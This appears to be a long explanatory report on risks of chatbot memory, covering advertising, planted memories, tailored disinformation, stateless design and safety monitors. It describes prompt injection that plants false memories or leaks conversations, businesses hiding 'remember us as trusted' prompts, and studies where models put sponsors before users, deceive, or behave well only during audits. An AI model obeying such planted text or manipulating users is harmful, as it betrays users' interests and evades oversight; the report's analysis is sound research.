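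ChatGPT users can switch off ad personalisation altogether or only the use of past chats and memory. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, people who decline personalisation still get ads based on the current topic and limited information such as their general location and device type. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone researching recipes who sees an ad for grocery delivery, which requires no memory of past chats.

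Memory matters more to advertising when the current conversation doesn't show what the user might need. If Dennis asked ChatGPT about overtime, a lender's advertisement could in principle appear below the answer because of the note about his rent arrears. Financial firms can advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria, and debt is not among the sensitive topics that the help page names. OpenAI's system would match the advertisement to Dennis without showing the lender his name or the note. Keeping the record private from advertisers therefore doesn't necessarily protect him from loan offers prompted by his arrears.

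OpenAI says it is building safeguards against narrow targeting and scams, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT's advertisements reach people in debt this way. The rule on sensitive topics governs where an advertisement can appear, but the help page does not explain whether a memory from a conversation about health could influence the advertisement beneath a recipe.

Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to help choose the posts and advertisements they see across its apps, which include Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might later see an advertisement for boots on Instagram. Meta excluded conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, and the change did not initially apply in the European Union, the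 United Kingdom or South Korea. People could opt out only by avoiding the assistant. They may also find it harder to connect an advertisement with a conversation when the two appear in different apps.

### Advertisements inside the answers

OpenAI promises to keep advertising out of ChatGPT's replies. Several research teams have examined what could happen if a company did not.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. Without telling participants, the researchers had marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, choosing them at random so that they would be no better on average than the rest. People picked sponsored books nearly three times as often when the chatbot tried to persuade them as when the books were placed prominently in search results.

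*Ads in AI Chatbots?* tested models in situations where the company's interests conflicted with the user's, and most of the models put the company first in many of those situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases. GPT 5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up sponsored options in 94%, and Qwen 3 Next hid unfavourable prices in 24%.

The models' behaviour also varied strongly with what they inferred about the user's social and economic position. This result bears most directly on memory, because a record of someone's job, neighbourhood and money worries would make that inference much easier. But the researchers measured what the models wrote, not actual financial losses.

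Labelling advertisements may not be enough to protect people. In *Ads That Talk Back*, a study of a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its answers, only two participants clicked on the disclosure. Many more tried to solve the problem by making requests to the chatbot, such as "Remove the portion about Nike, please." *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same research as showing that people often miss such advertisements when there is no disclosure, but trust the chatbot less when they see a disclosure. A company that discloses its advertising may therefore lose users' trust, which gives an advantage to competitors that hide theirs.

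### Planted memories

Outside attackers can't set a chatbot's instructions, but they may be able to write to its memory. A language model receives the user's request, the stored memories and any web page or document the chatbot opens as one stretch of text. It has no completely reliable way to tell material it should read from instructions it should follow. Attackers can therefore hide instructions in outside content, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

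An instruction hidden in a web page normally affects a stateless chatbot only until the session ends. If the chatbot has memory and the instruction leads it to save something, the saved entry can reappear in later sessions unrelated to that page.

Suppose Dennis asks an assistant to summarise an article about knee supports. Hidden text in the article causes the assistant to save a note that one brand is the most trustworthy. A month later he asks which support to buy, and the assistant retrieves the note and lists that brand first. He has forgotten the article, and the recommendation appears to come from an assistant that knows about his knee.

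In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could plant false memories in ChatGPT. He got it to save that its user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat. He later showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app keep sending a user's conversations to an attacker. OpenAI blocked this way of leaking data, but untrusted content could still plant memories at the time.

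By 2026 ordinary businesses were trying something similar to promote themselves. In February, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 prompts from 31 companies telling AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The companies had placed the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Most of these firms presumably wanted customers and did not think of themselves as attackers, but others could use the same technique to promote a fraudulent investment or a fake cure.

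Microsoft's report is good evidence that companies try this, but it does not show how often the assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. Microsoft said it had added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and other companies also change their defences often, so a technique that works one month may fail the next.

Mao and colleagues' tests of AI agents give some idea of what a successful attempt could do. The dubious claims in those tests came from the user, not an attacker, but the agents relied more on claims they had saved and sometimes made them sound more authoritative when recording them. An advertiser's boast could likewise be saved as an established fact.

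A planted note about knee supports would stand out to anyone who looked through a short list of saved facts. But if the product shows only a summary of its memory, Dennis might never see the note. Moving to another chatbot might not help, because the tools that copy memories between services could copy the planted one too.

An attacker could also read the record instead of adding to it. A thief who got into Dennis's account would find details of his health, family, debts and shift pattern in one place. A caller who knows the date of his operation could pass for the hospital, and one who knows about his rent arrears could pass for his landlord. Criminals already do this with information from stolen emails and social media, but memory would save them the work of piecing the facts together, and it might include some that Dennis has never written down anywhere else.

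### From a profile to a tailored falsehood

To tailor disinformation, propagandists need a profile of the target, a false message that suits the profile, and a way to deliver it. For Dennis, the profile might record that he drives a bus, worries about his job and distrusts the council. The message could be a forged council plan to replace drivers with driverless buses by spring. It would then have to reach him from a source he is inclined to believe.

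Language models have made it cheap to write messages tailored to personality. Meguellati and colleagues had a model write advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism, two standard personality traits. The 400 participants chose the model's advertisements 51.1% of the time and those of human experts 48.9% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's advertisements cost almost nothing to produce. The advertisements were honest and the study measured preferences rather than beliefs, but a propagandist could save money in the same way.

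Companies train their models to refuse requests for disinformation, but asking for disinformation tailored to a particular audience may weaken that safeguard. In tests published in December 2024, Aneta Zugecova and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia asked several models to write false news articles aimed at particular groups. Most of the models complied, and they refused less often when the request specified a target group. These models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

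Tailoring is inexpensive, but in the largest experiments personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Those experiments had a captive audience, while a real campaign has to get people's attention first. A profile could help the campaign do that by informing its choice of which group or account to use.

#### Campaigns that bring their own profiles

In most versions of this threat, the propagandist gathers profiles of the targets from other sources and uses a language model to write messages based on them. The targets never talk to that model, so it makes no difference whether their own chatbots remember them.

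The best-known documents describing such a system come from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made them public in August 2025. The documents describe software that collects social media data, builds profiles of people, and uses AI to produce posts tailored to them, to be published through networks of fake accounts. According to Goldstein and Benson, the company had worked on influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

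GoLaxy disputed this account. Even if the documents are authentic, some describe what the company hoped its product would do, and a propaganda firm has the same reason to exaggerate as Cambridge Analytica had. The profiles also do not show that anyone on the list received a falsehood written for them, let alone believed it. The documents do show what sort of data such a firm would want. That data came from public platforms and similar sources, not from conversations with a chatbot.

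The University of Zurich's covert experiment followed the same pattern, since its bots found their targets on a public forum. Requiring all chatbots to forget their users would not have stopped either operation.

#### A chatbot that misleads its own user

Memory becomes important if the chatbot that knows the user also spreads the falsehood. It could then handle all three steps, because it already has a profile of the user, can write the message, and has the attention of someone who may trust it. Erickson lists political propaganda among the harms a fake friend can do, and the friend's memory would help most with propaganda of this kind.

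A propagandist needs some control over a chatbot to use it in this way. The company could give the model a political slant, or a government could order a company under its authority to do so. An outsider could try to plant political claims in what a chatbot remembers about its users, with the techniques that businesses already use for advertising. An outsider can also try to influence what chatbots find when they search the web, without altering their memories. The monitoring company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in about a third of its tests. NewsGuard built the tests around falsehoods it knew the network had spread, so the figure would be far lower for ordinary questions. The falsehoods also weren't tailored to what a chatbot knew about each user.

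The closest test of a trusted assistant with a hidden political purpose is Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, in which a chatbot's covert arguments about basic income barely moved opinions. The experiment did not involve falsehoods, and the researchers did not tell the chatbot to exploit the information it had about each person. A government that controlled a popular chatbot could use both tactics, and could target only the few people whose records showed that they were frightened or angry that week.

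There is no well-documented public case of an influence campaign that used a chatbot's memory of its users, but such a campaign would be hard to detect. Researchers can find fake accounts on a public platform by noticing that they post the same things at the same times. A chatbot's tailored replies are private, so Dennis would have to compare his chatbot's answers with the answers other drivers got to notice that it had told him something different.

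## What a stateless design removes and what it leaves

If companies, thieves and propagandists can all exploit what a chatbot remembers, one remedy is for it to remember nothing. The argument for stateless chatbots goes like this:

1. Memory gives the user and the chatbot a shared history, gives the chatbot a profile of the user's weaknesses, and makes it seem like the same partner from one session to the next.
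2. The history, the profile and the continuing partner deepen attachment and make manipulation more effective.
3. A chatbot that forgets its user after each session has none of them.
4. So people who use stateless chatbots should become less attached to them and be harder to manipulate.

The trials that compared chatbots with and without memory found at most small average effects on attachment, which weakens the second step. The problem with the third step is that a chatbot can get much of what memory provides in other ways.

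### Who argues for forgetting

Most critics of chatbot memory do not call for stateless chatbots. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) warns that systems with better memories will feel more relational and deepen emotional dependence. *On the Ethical Considerations of Generative Agents* (2024) lists memory, a persona and the ability to reflect as three features that make such agents seem human. It criticizes existing advice for mostly managing parasocial relationships instead of avoiding them, and for often leaving users to spot the problem themselves. DOC's *To grow, we must forget… but now AI remembers everything* defends forgetting in general, as a useful feature of human minds that machines lack.

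DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, makes the most detailed case against careless use of memory. DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is concerned with agents that act in the world, including robots, and with their memories of particular events. The paper lists four risks, and emotional attachment is not one of them:

- **Deception.** An agent that misleads people over a long period has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told them.
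- **Unwanted retention.** Relatives, companies or governments could use an agent's memories to spy on people.
- **Unpredictability.** A household robot that once saw its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour might later walk into the neighbour's flat and take some.
- **Situational awareness.** An agent could learn when safety audits tend to happen and behave well only then.

The evidence linking memory to deception is weaker than it looks. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad lasts for one task rather than across sessions, so a stateless chatbot could have one too.

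DeChant recommends controlling an agent's memory rather than abolishing it. Under these recommendations, people could read the agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them cleanly from the rest of the system, but the agent could not alter them once it had made them. The last rule would exclude designs like Chhikara and colleagues', in which the model updates and deletes its own entries. DeChant also expects memory to have safety benefits, because a record of what an agent did helps people monitor and explain its behaviour.

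Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, objects to Sam Altman's vision of "AI systems that get to know you over your life". Ireri, a researcher at the ILINA Program, an AI governance organisation in Kenya, points out that few people know anyone for a lifetime, which limits how much any one person can influence another. Dennis's doctor, manager and daughter each know a different part of him, whereas a chatbot could know all three.

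Ireri proposes clearer information about what companies store, meaningful consent, and memory that serves a proper purpose, such as memory confined to one project. A chatbot could meet all these conditions and still remember its users for years. Ireri's main evidence also comes from tailoring that didn't use a chatbot's memory, including the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, in which a language model inferred people's traits from about 100 of their posts and comments.

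### Whether forgetting removes the shared history

Some of the best evidence for the stateless argument comes from *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), a study of people who had repeated sessions with an AI system. The quality of a session mattered mainly during that session, while perceived memory, the user's sense that the system remembered them, had the clearest link to later changes in the relationship. After the system forgot things, as a stateless chatbot would after every session, one participant began to treat it as speaking practice "rather than trying to build a relationship".

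However, perceived memory depended on how familiar the system already was, how much people enjoyed using it and how much they had told it, as well as on what it could remember. Some people might therefore feel remembered by a chatbot that had forgotten them. The participant may also have lost interest because the system didn't do what it was supposed to do. A chatbot that never claims to remember might not cause the same disappointment.

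Even if a chatbot stores no history, the user remembers it and can supply it again. Dennis could save each night's conversation in a document and paste it in the next evening. People who care about a chatbot already do similar work to repair the relationship when the chatbot forgets something important. A company could prevent this only by refusing long pasted texts, but then Dennis couldn't paste in a long letter from the council and ask for help with it.

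A stateless chatbot forgets only when a conversation closes, so a user can keep it from forgetting by not ending the session. *DelusionEval* (2026) shows how much a chatbot's behaviour can change within one conversation. The researchers took chat logs from 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, gave models parts of those conversations and classified the replies. Although the test used no memory system, including 100 more of the earlier messages raised the share of GPT-5.4's replies with relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and the share with delusion-linked behaviour by about 4. The exact figures may not apply to other users because the logs came from so few people, but long conversations can evidently have some of the effects that critics attribute to memory.

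The same study leaves open the possibility that memory makes this behaviour worse. When the researchers replayed the conversations with GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies, it showed far less of the behaviour than the original transcripts did. They suggest that memory from other conversations may have influenced the original replies, though hidden instructions or a different version of the model could also have done so.

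A stateless design would therefore need a rule about when sessions end, such as closing every thread overnight.

### Whether forgetting removes the profile

A stateless chatbot can still find and exploit a person's weaknesses within a single conversation. If a user mentions his rent, his wife's death and his early shifts in one evening, the chatbot can use all three to manipulate him that same evening. Deleting the conversation afterwards protects him mainly from later exploitation, such as a loan offer timed for his worst week.

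A company could still give a stateless chatbot information about its user by having a program add it to the system prompt at the start of each session. The program can add anything, including a marketing file, recent purchases or traits inferred from social media. The chatbot would keep nothing between sessions but would start each one with a profile, like the survey group's chatbot in the DeepMind trial. To remove the profile, the company would have to limit what goes into the prompt as well as what the chatbot keeps.

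The company may also keep the conversations after the chatbot has forgotten them. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) distinguishes between users' privacy from the companion and their privacy from the company that runs it. It warns that a humanlike design can make people lower their guard, and that users experience losing their history as a reset of the relationship. If only the chatbot forgot, Dennis would lose the companion that knew him, while the company could still use the record to choose advertisements or hand it over to a court. He might also confide more because he believed nobody would remember what he said.

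### Whether forgetting removes the partner

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* identifies three qualities that can strengthen a teenager's bond with a companion chatbot: attentive replies in the moment, continuity over time and a stable personality. A stateless design removes only the continuity. A chatbot with no memory can still reply attentively and have the same name, voice and sense of humour every night. For continuity, the study recommends memory that users can control and reset, because users differ in what they want a companion to remember.

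Warmth alone may be enough to sustain a bond. In the Oxford trial, attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about that warm. A company that switched off memory and changed nothing else would still offer roughly the personality that produced the most attachment. Users' protests over changed companions also suggest that many care about a companion's character at least as much as the facts it stores.

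### Harms that forgetting blocks, weakens or leaves alone

Stateless design works best against harms that depend on information carried over between sessions, because a stateless chatbot stores none. Planted memories are one example. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes another that requires no attacker. In its tests, ordinary conversations gradually distorted what personalised agents had stored, with all four underlying models.

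The table compares the main harms. "Weakens" means that forgetting removes one cause or opportunity but leaves others.

| Harm | Effect of forgetting | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Planted or distorted memories | Blocks | A hidden instruction can still work until the session ends |
| Excessive agreement based on stored opinions | Weakens | Users can state their opinions again, and many models agree too readily without a profile |
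| Attachment that grows with a shared history | Weakens | Long threads, pasted conversations and the user's own memory |
| Offers timed for a bad week | Weakens | Company logs, outside data and anything the user mentions that day |
| Theft of personal information | Weakens | Logs that the company keeps |
| Attachment to a warm, stable character | Leaves untouched | The same character every night |
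| Pressure on users who say goodbye | Leaves untouched | De Freitas and colleagues found it after only four pairs of messages |
| Harmful beliefs that build up in one long conversation | Leaves untouched | Any thread without a limit |
| Falsehoods tailored from public data | Leaves untouched | Campaigns that never use the target's own chatbot |

These entries are judgements about how each harm works, since most of these combinations haven't been tested directly. They also assume that the company changes only the chatbot's memory. Forgetting would weaken several harms much further if the company also kept sessions short, used no outside data and deleted logs quickly. But those are separate rules, and a company could adopt some of them without making its chatbot stateless.

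### What forgetting would cost

The most obvious drawback is that Dennis would have to explain his knee, his shifts and his daughter's allergy whenever they mattered. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up*, users associated well-chosen memories with immersion and a sense of shared experience. They disliked it when a companion returned to something they considered settled or brought personal facts into an unrelated task, and one frequent user reported bad experiences with memory every three or four days. A stateless chatbot would prevent those bad experiences, but it would also remove the well-chosen memories that others valued. *Before Bringing It Up* concludes that preventing unwanted reminders should not sacrifice the continuity people expect.

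Continuity matters more in teaching and care, because the useful information is often a pattern that the user hasn't noticed. Suppose Dennis's daughter revises chemistry with a chatbot and makes the same mistake with moles every week. A stateless tutor would correct it each time as though it were new. She could bring her own notes to each session, but she couldn't write down that she keeps making the mistake unless she had noticed it. Dennis would have the same problem if his knee took slightly longer to loosen up each morning after his operation.

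A record of someone's vulnerabilities can also make a chatbot more careful. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps track of the user's boundaries, commitments and vulnerabilities and adjusts its responses to them. If Dennis has asked a chatbot not to encourage him to drink, but it keeps no memory of the request, it might suggest a pint after a bad shift. A record of that request could help prevent this, but it could also help a dishonest company sell him beer.

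Removing memory from chatbots that people already use would also leave some users grieving for the companion they had lost. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) instead recommends that designers let people keep their shared history when a system changes, partly to avoid distressing those who have become attached.

### Ten warning signs in one night or ten weeks

The most serious drawback is that a stateless chatbot can't detect when someone is slowly getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues compare two scenarios in which a user shows signs of mental health difficulties ten times. In the first, all ten occur in one conversation, which may reflect curiosity or an exploratory discussion. In the second, they occur once a week for ten weeks, which may indicate a more dangerous pattern.

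A stateless chatbot would have all ten signs in its context window if they appeared in one conversation, but never more than one if they were spread across ten conversations, even if the total amount of text were similar. It would therefore miss the pattern in what may be the more dangerous case. If Dennis wrote every Sunday for ten weeks that he couldn't see the point of getting up, he might get ten kind replies, each suitable for someone having one bad day.

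Memory would not solve this problem on its own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that language models often misjudge how much time has passed, even when they have exact dates. A model that treated ten remarks over ten weeks like ten remarks in one evening could still respond badly. It could also mistake silence for a sign that the user is fine, since people who are struggling may stop saying so.

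The problem also arises within a session. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each of a chatbot's replies may look harmless while the whole conversation shows a user's psychosis getting worse. Someone has to assess the full sequence, which requires a record when the problem develops over weeks.

### Whether a separate monitor could keep the record

Defenders of stateless design can reply that the chatbot doesn't have to keep this record itself. A separate program could look for warning signs across sessions, while the chatbot greeted Dennis each night knowing nothing about him. DeChant's paper offers some support for this arrangement, arguing that an agent's own history is easier to withhold from it than facts about the world, which it could find on the internet.

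OpenAI has built something similar, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls "safety summaries". These are short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from the memory it uses for personalisation. In OpenAI's tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If these are relative gains, the 39% could mean a rise from 20% to about 28% or from 60% to about 83%.

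ChatGPT reads these summaries when it judges that there is a serious safety concern, so they are a narrow form of memory. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that keeping such a record for safety need not make a chatbot feel more familiar, although OpenAI did not measure attachment.

A monitor could reveal less to the chatbot, or nothing. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), giving a chatbot a score for delusion-related language at each turn reduced or reversed the increase in such language over long conversations. The experiment used scores only within a conversation, but a monitor could also carry a score from one session to the next without passing on what the user had said. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) applies a similar idea to attachment, using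 a separate model to screen conversations for parasocial cues.

The monitor could also alert a person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or carer. OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers find signs that the user is at risk. In principle, this could work with a stateless chatbot if the monitor kept enough information to detect the pattern.

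When few users are in danger, even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 users are in serious danger, a monitor that correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 people who are in danger and 999 who are not. Only about one alert in twelve would be right. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations.

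The monitor's record would also be more sensitive than most chatbot memories, because it would consist of people's worst moments. Mitchell and colleagues recommend techniques that keep data on users' devices or add random noise before anyone collects it. Adding noise still allows good estimates of how many people are in distress, but makes it harder to identify who needs help. A company with such a monitor would still keep information about its users, even if its chatbot kept none.

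### A trial that could settle the matter

The claim about what a stateless design removes still needs a direct test. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science, found little evidence that could show which design features cause emotional harm across the population. A trial of memory would have to be larger and longer than existing trials, and it would have to turn off the chatbot's memory at some point.

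The Oxford trial gives an idea of the size. With about 1,000 people in each group, its margin of error for memory's effect on seeing the chatbot as a friend was about 2.5 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.28. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points, a trial needs a standard error of about d / 2.8. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the group size, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

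n = 1,000 × (2.8 × 1.28 / d)<sup>2</sup>

Detecting a difference of 2 points would require about 3,200 people per group, and detecting 1 point would require about 12,800, if the other measures vary about as much as this one did.

A trial could therefore aim to finish with 12,800 adults. Half should already use chatbots for company at least once a week, because they are the most likely to be affected and the earlier trials included few of them. The other half should be ordinary users. About 11% of participants did not finish the four-week Oxford trial, so a year-long trial would have to recruit many more than 12,800.

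#### What would vary

For the first six months, the researchers would randomly assign each person to a chatbot with or without memory and with ordinary or reduced warmth. Memory would work as it does in commercial products, where a chatbot may openly refer to the past, for example by asking about a user's operation last month. Apart from what the memory required, the chatbots would have the same instructions, to avoid the ambiguity in the DeepMind trial. Every thread would close overnight so that an old conversation couldn't serve as a memory.

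After six months, the chatbot's memory would be turned off for a randomly chosen half of the people who had it, and the trial would continue for another six months. About 3,200 people would lose the feature and 3,200 would keep it. The researchers would tell everyone in advance that this might happen and let them save a copy of their record. They would also have to count how often people pasted old conversations back in or moved to another chatbot, because either would weaken the comparison.

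#### What the researchers would measure

The trial could reuse Kirk and colleagues' weekly questions about attachment and their standard questionnaires on emotional and social health. The researchers should also record what people do, including how long they talk, how much they reveal and whether they leave when offered a rival chatbot. They should report how many people become much more distressed, as well as the average change in distress.

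The timing of measurements would matter most after the chatbot's memory was removed, because people who had just lost a familiar companion might be more distressed for a week or two, even if the change later weakened their attachment. Measurements after one week, one month, three months and six months would show whether the distress faded and whether attachment then fell below that of people whose chatbots still remembered them.

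Researchers need a way to test for manipulation that leaves nobody worse off. With participants' general consent, the chatbot could occasionally recommend a £9 voucher over a £10 one, and the researchers could make up the difference afterwards. They would randomly vary whether the pitch used remembered facts, and whether it came at an ordinary moment or when the person seemed, from the record, to be tired or worried. This would test how much choosing the right moment adds to the pitch's effect, which the persuasion experiments did not measure.

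To find out whether a chatbot misses slow deterioration, researchers should not leave real people without help. A safety monitor would have to cover every group. Simulated users could play out the ten-week scenario with each version of the chatbot, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated users can become unrealistic over long periods, so clinicians would need to check the conversations.

The trial's results could still be skewed, because people behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and those who agree to join may differ from those who don't. Running the trial inside an existing app would make it more natural but would need a company's cooperation, and companies hold most of the long-term data. Participants should also be able to change what they share during the year, since they can't know when they consent what they will later confide.

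The researchers should decide beforehand what result would count against the removal claim. For example, they could treat any difference smaller than 2 points as too small to justify the drawbacks of forgetting. If people's attachment differed by less than that after six months without memory, and pitches worked about as well without the remembered facts and timing, the case for stateless chatbots would have to rest on privacy and security instead.

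## Product controls and laws that limit memory

Most products and laws that restrict a chatbot's memory don't eliminate it. Users can open a temporary chat, delete an entry or keep one subject in its own project. Companies can leave memory off until a user asks for it, set entries to expire, or limit which memories the model may use for a given question. Legislators have started to write similar limits into law, and one New York act comes close to requiring stateless chatbots for children.

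### Limits on what a chatbot keeps and uses

There seems to be no published trial that gave only some users one of these controls and compared their attachment or resistance to manipulation with that of the other users. The table therefore gives the closest evidence, some of which comes from tests on models.

| Measure | Harm it mainly addresses | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | One sensitive conversation entering the record | Cox and colleagues found that a promise to forget made people more comfortable when they discussed loneliness first |
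| Memory off by default | Records of people who never chose to have one | None on attachment or manipulation |
| Editing and deletion | Mistakes, outdated facts and planted entries | Correcting an AI agent's notes reduced later failures only slightly in Mao and colleagues' tests |
| Memory confined to a project | Facts from one part of life turning up in another | None on attachment or manipulation |
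| Expiry dates | Outdated facts and a record that keeps growing | None on attachment or manipulation |
| Rules on which memories to use | Irrelevant or overly agreeable replies | Tests on models, where stricter rules often made useful recall worse |

Three of these measures depend on the user acting at the right moment. To use a temporary chat, Dennis would have to know at the start of the evening that he would end up talking about his wife. To delete a false entry from his profile, he would have to know that it was false. Even after he deleted it, a product that also searches old conversations could still find his original remark. A project works well for his rent arrears, which he can anticipate discussing, but a project about his bereavement could build up as much shared history as an ordinary chat.

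Defaults and expiry dates protect even people who never open a settings page. But expiry dates prevent some harms better than others. If every entry disappeared after 90 days, a widower's chatbot could no longer mention the anniversary of his wife's death, and the shared history that might deepen his attachment would stay short. The chatbot could still offer him a loan because it knows he is behind on his rent this week.

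Rules about how memories may be used are the most precise of these measures. Such a rule could let the chatbot use the note about Dennis's knee to choose a walk but not to recommend a product. The rule is easier to check if the software enforces it, for example by never sending memories to the system that picks advertisements. A written instruction telling the model to be discreet is weaker, as the tests on sycophancy showed.

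### Asking before remembering

*Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) combines several of these limits in one design. Gumi is a companion chatbot with a personality and an invented life, and Relic is the software that controls what Gumi may remember and when it may mention it. Memory is off unless the user's consent covers it.

Nothing enters this memory until the user confirms the wording. In Verì's example, a user says, "I'm moving too fast today; I barely slept." Gumi replies to the remark first, then offers to remember "moving too fast" and "barely slept" and ask about them the next day. If the user agrees, Relic stores those words with an expiry date, a count of how often Gumi has recalled them, and a record of whether it may follow up.

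By default, Gumi may follow up once, and then the permission lapses. Before sending anything, the program checks whether the user has paused this kind of memory, whether it is a quiet hour, and whether Gumi has already raised the subject too often. It may then send nothing. If Gumi later describes the user as "accelerated" and the user answers "not accelerated, just happy", the correction replaces the old wording. Users can also pause a whole subject, which keeps the record but stops Gumi from using it, or tell Gumi to forget one item.

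If the system detects growing dependence, it shows that to the researchers and gives Gumi only instructions on how to behave, such as writing less often or avoiding any suggestion that the user needs nobody else. Gumi never receives the label, so the warning can't become a memory. Although Gumi remembers its users, a stateless chatbot would need a similar separate monitor.

The confirmation step addresses two problems that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's saved list. ChatGPT had added nearly all the entries without being asked, and some had little support in what the user had said. If a chatbot had to ask "Shall I remember that you like Nirvana?", the user could reply that the question was for a teenage son. Confirmation would also make it harder to plant a memory, because the user would see the proposed entry. But a user can confirm something false, and frequent requests could become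 as tiresome as cookie banners.

The design may do little to limit attachment. Verì wants Gumi to feel continuous, and a companion that asks permission to remember what someone said may seem more caring than one that saves it silently.

So far there is almost no evidence either way. Verì tried the system for about a month in the summer of 2026 with himself and one person he knew. He gave the naturalness of his conversations a median rating of 5 out of 5, and the other participant gave a median of 3. Neither deliberately used the steps for creating, correcting, pausing or forgetting memories, so the pilot didn't test the controls. The software is also unfinished. Some live conversations bypass parts of it, Verì has not verified that a deletion reaches every copy, and users have no screen for inspecting their record.

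### Watching for signs of a parasocial bond

Another approach leaves memory alone and changes what the chatbot says. The most direct attempt to prevent attachment this way is *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, the 2025 proposal for a second model that screens conversations.

The second model, Claude Opus 4.1 in the test, checks after every message from either side whether the whole conversation so far shows a parasocial relationship between user and chatbot. It runs this check five times because its answers can vary. If the number of "yes" answers reaches a set threshold, the system stops the conversation or rewrites the chatbot's reply.

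To test the idea, the researchers had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. Ten showed a parasocial relationship developing, ten had a sycophantic chatbot but no such relationship, and ten had neither. The table shows how many conversations of each kind the system would have blocked.

| Votes needed | Parasocial | Sycophantic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
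| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

When the system required all five votes, it made no mistakes and caught the parasocial conversations after an average of 2.2 messages. It caught one after the opening message, because the user told the chatbot, "You're the only source I trust now."

A perfect score on so few conversations doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. A monitor that missed a quarter of parasocial conversations would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time, since 0.75<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.056. One that wrongly flagged an eighth of the others would still raise no false alarms in 20 about 7% of the time. Real conversations are also likely to be harder to classify. According to the paper, parasocial cues often emerge gradually, but its artificial users showed them almost at once. Claude both wrote and judged the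 conversations, so it may have used the same idea of what a parasocial relationship sounds like for both tasks.

Because of the confusion with sycophancy, a company that lowered the threshold to catch subtler cases would start interrupting people whose chatbot was merely too agreeable. Intervening in those cases might be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would need a different response. The method also uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot, because each exchange requires ten extra readings of the conversation.

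The researchers did not test the blocking or rewriting on anyone. Dennis might accept a softened reply, or he might feel rejected if the chatbot suddenly ended the conversation on the anniversary of his wife's death. A monitor that reads only the current conversation would work equally well on a stateless chatbot, and would not detect a bond that formed over many short, unremarkable sessions.

### How far models encourage a user who is becoming attached

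*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured how models respond when a user gradually comes to treat them as a person (anthropomorphism), a loved one (attachment) or a substitute for other people (dependency). Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including Ray, a 58-year-old widower who begins with small talk about finding something to do.

Each simulated user escalated in one of the three ways, in all three at once, or, for comparison, not at all. For attachment, the user first thanked the chatbot a little too warmly, then claimed a real connection, and finally treated the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their life. The researchers ran every combination of the five users and four conditions five times on each of eight models, which gave 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges.

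Two other models then scored each reply on seven signals, such as accepting that the chatbot has feelings or agreeing to replace the user's friends. A score of 0 meant the chatbot kept a boundary, 1 meant it was neutral, 2 meant it mildly encouraged the user and 3 meant it actively did so. The table gives the average scores from Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, across all conditions.

| Company | First model | Second model |
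|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.14 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano: 0.39 | GPT-5: 0.40 |
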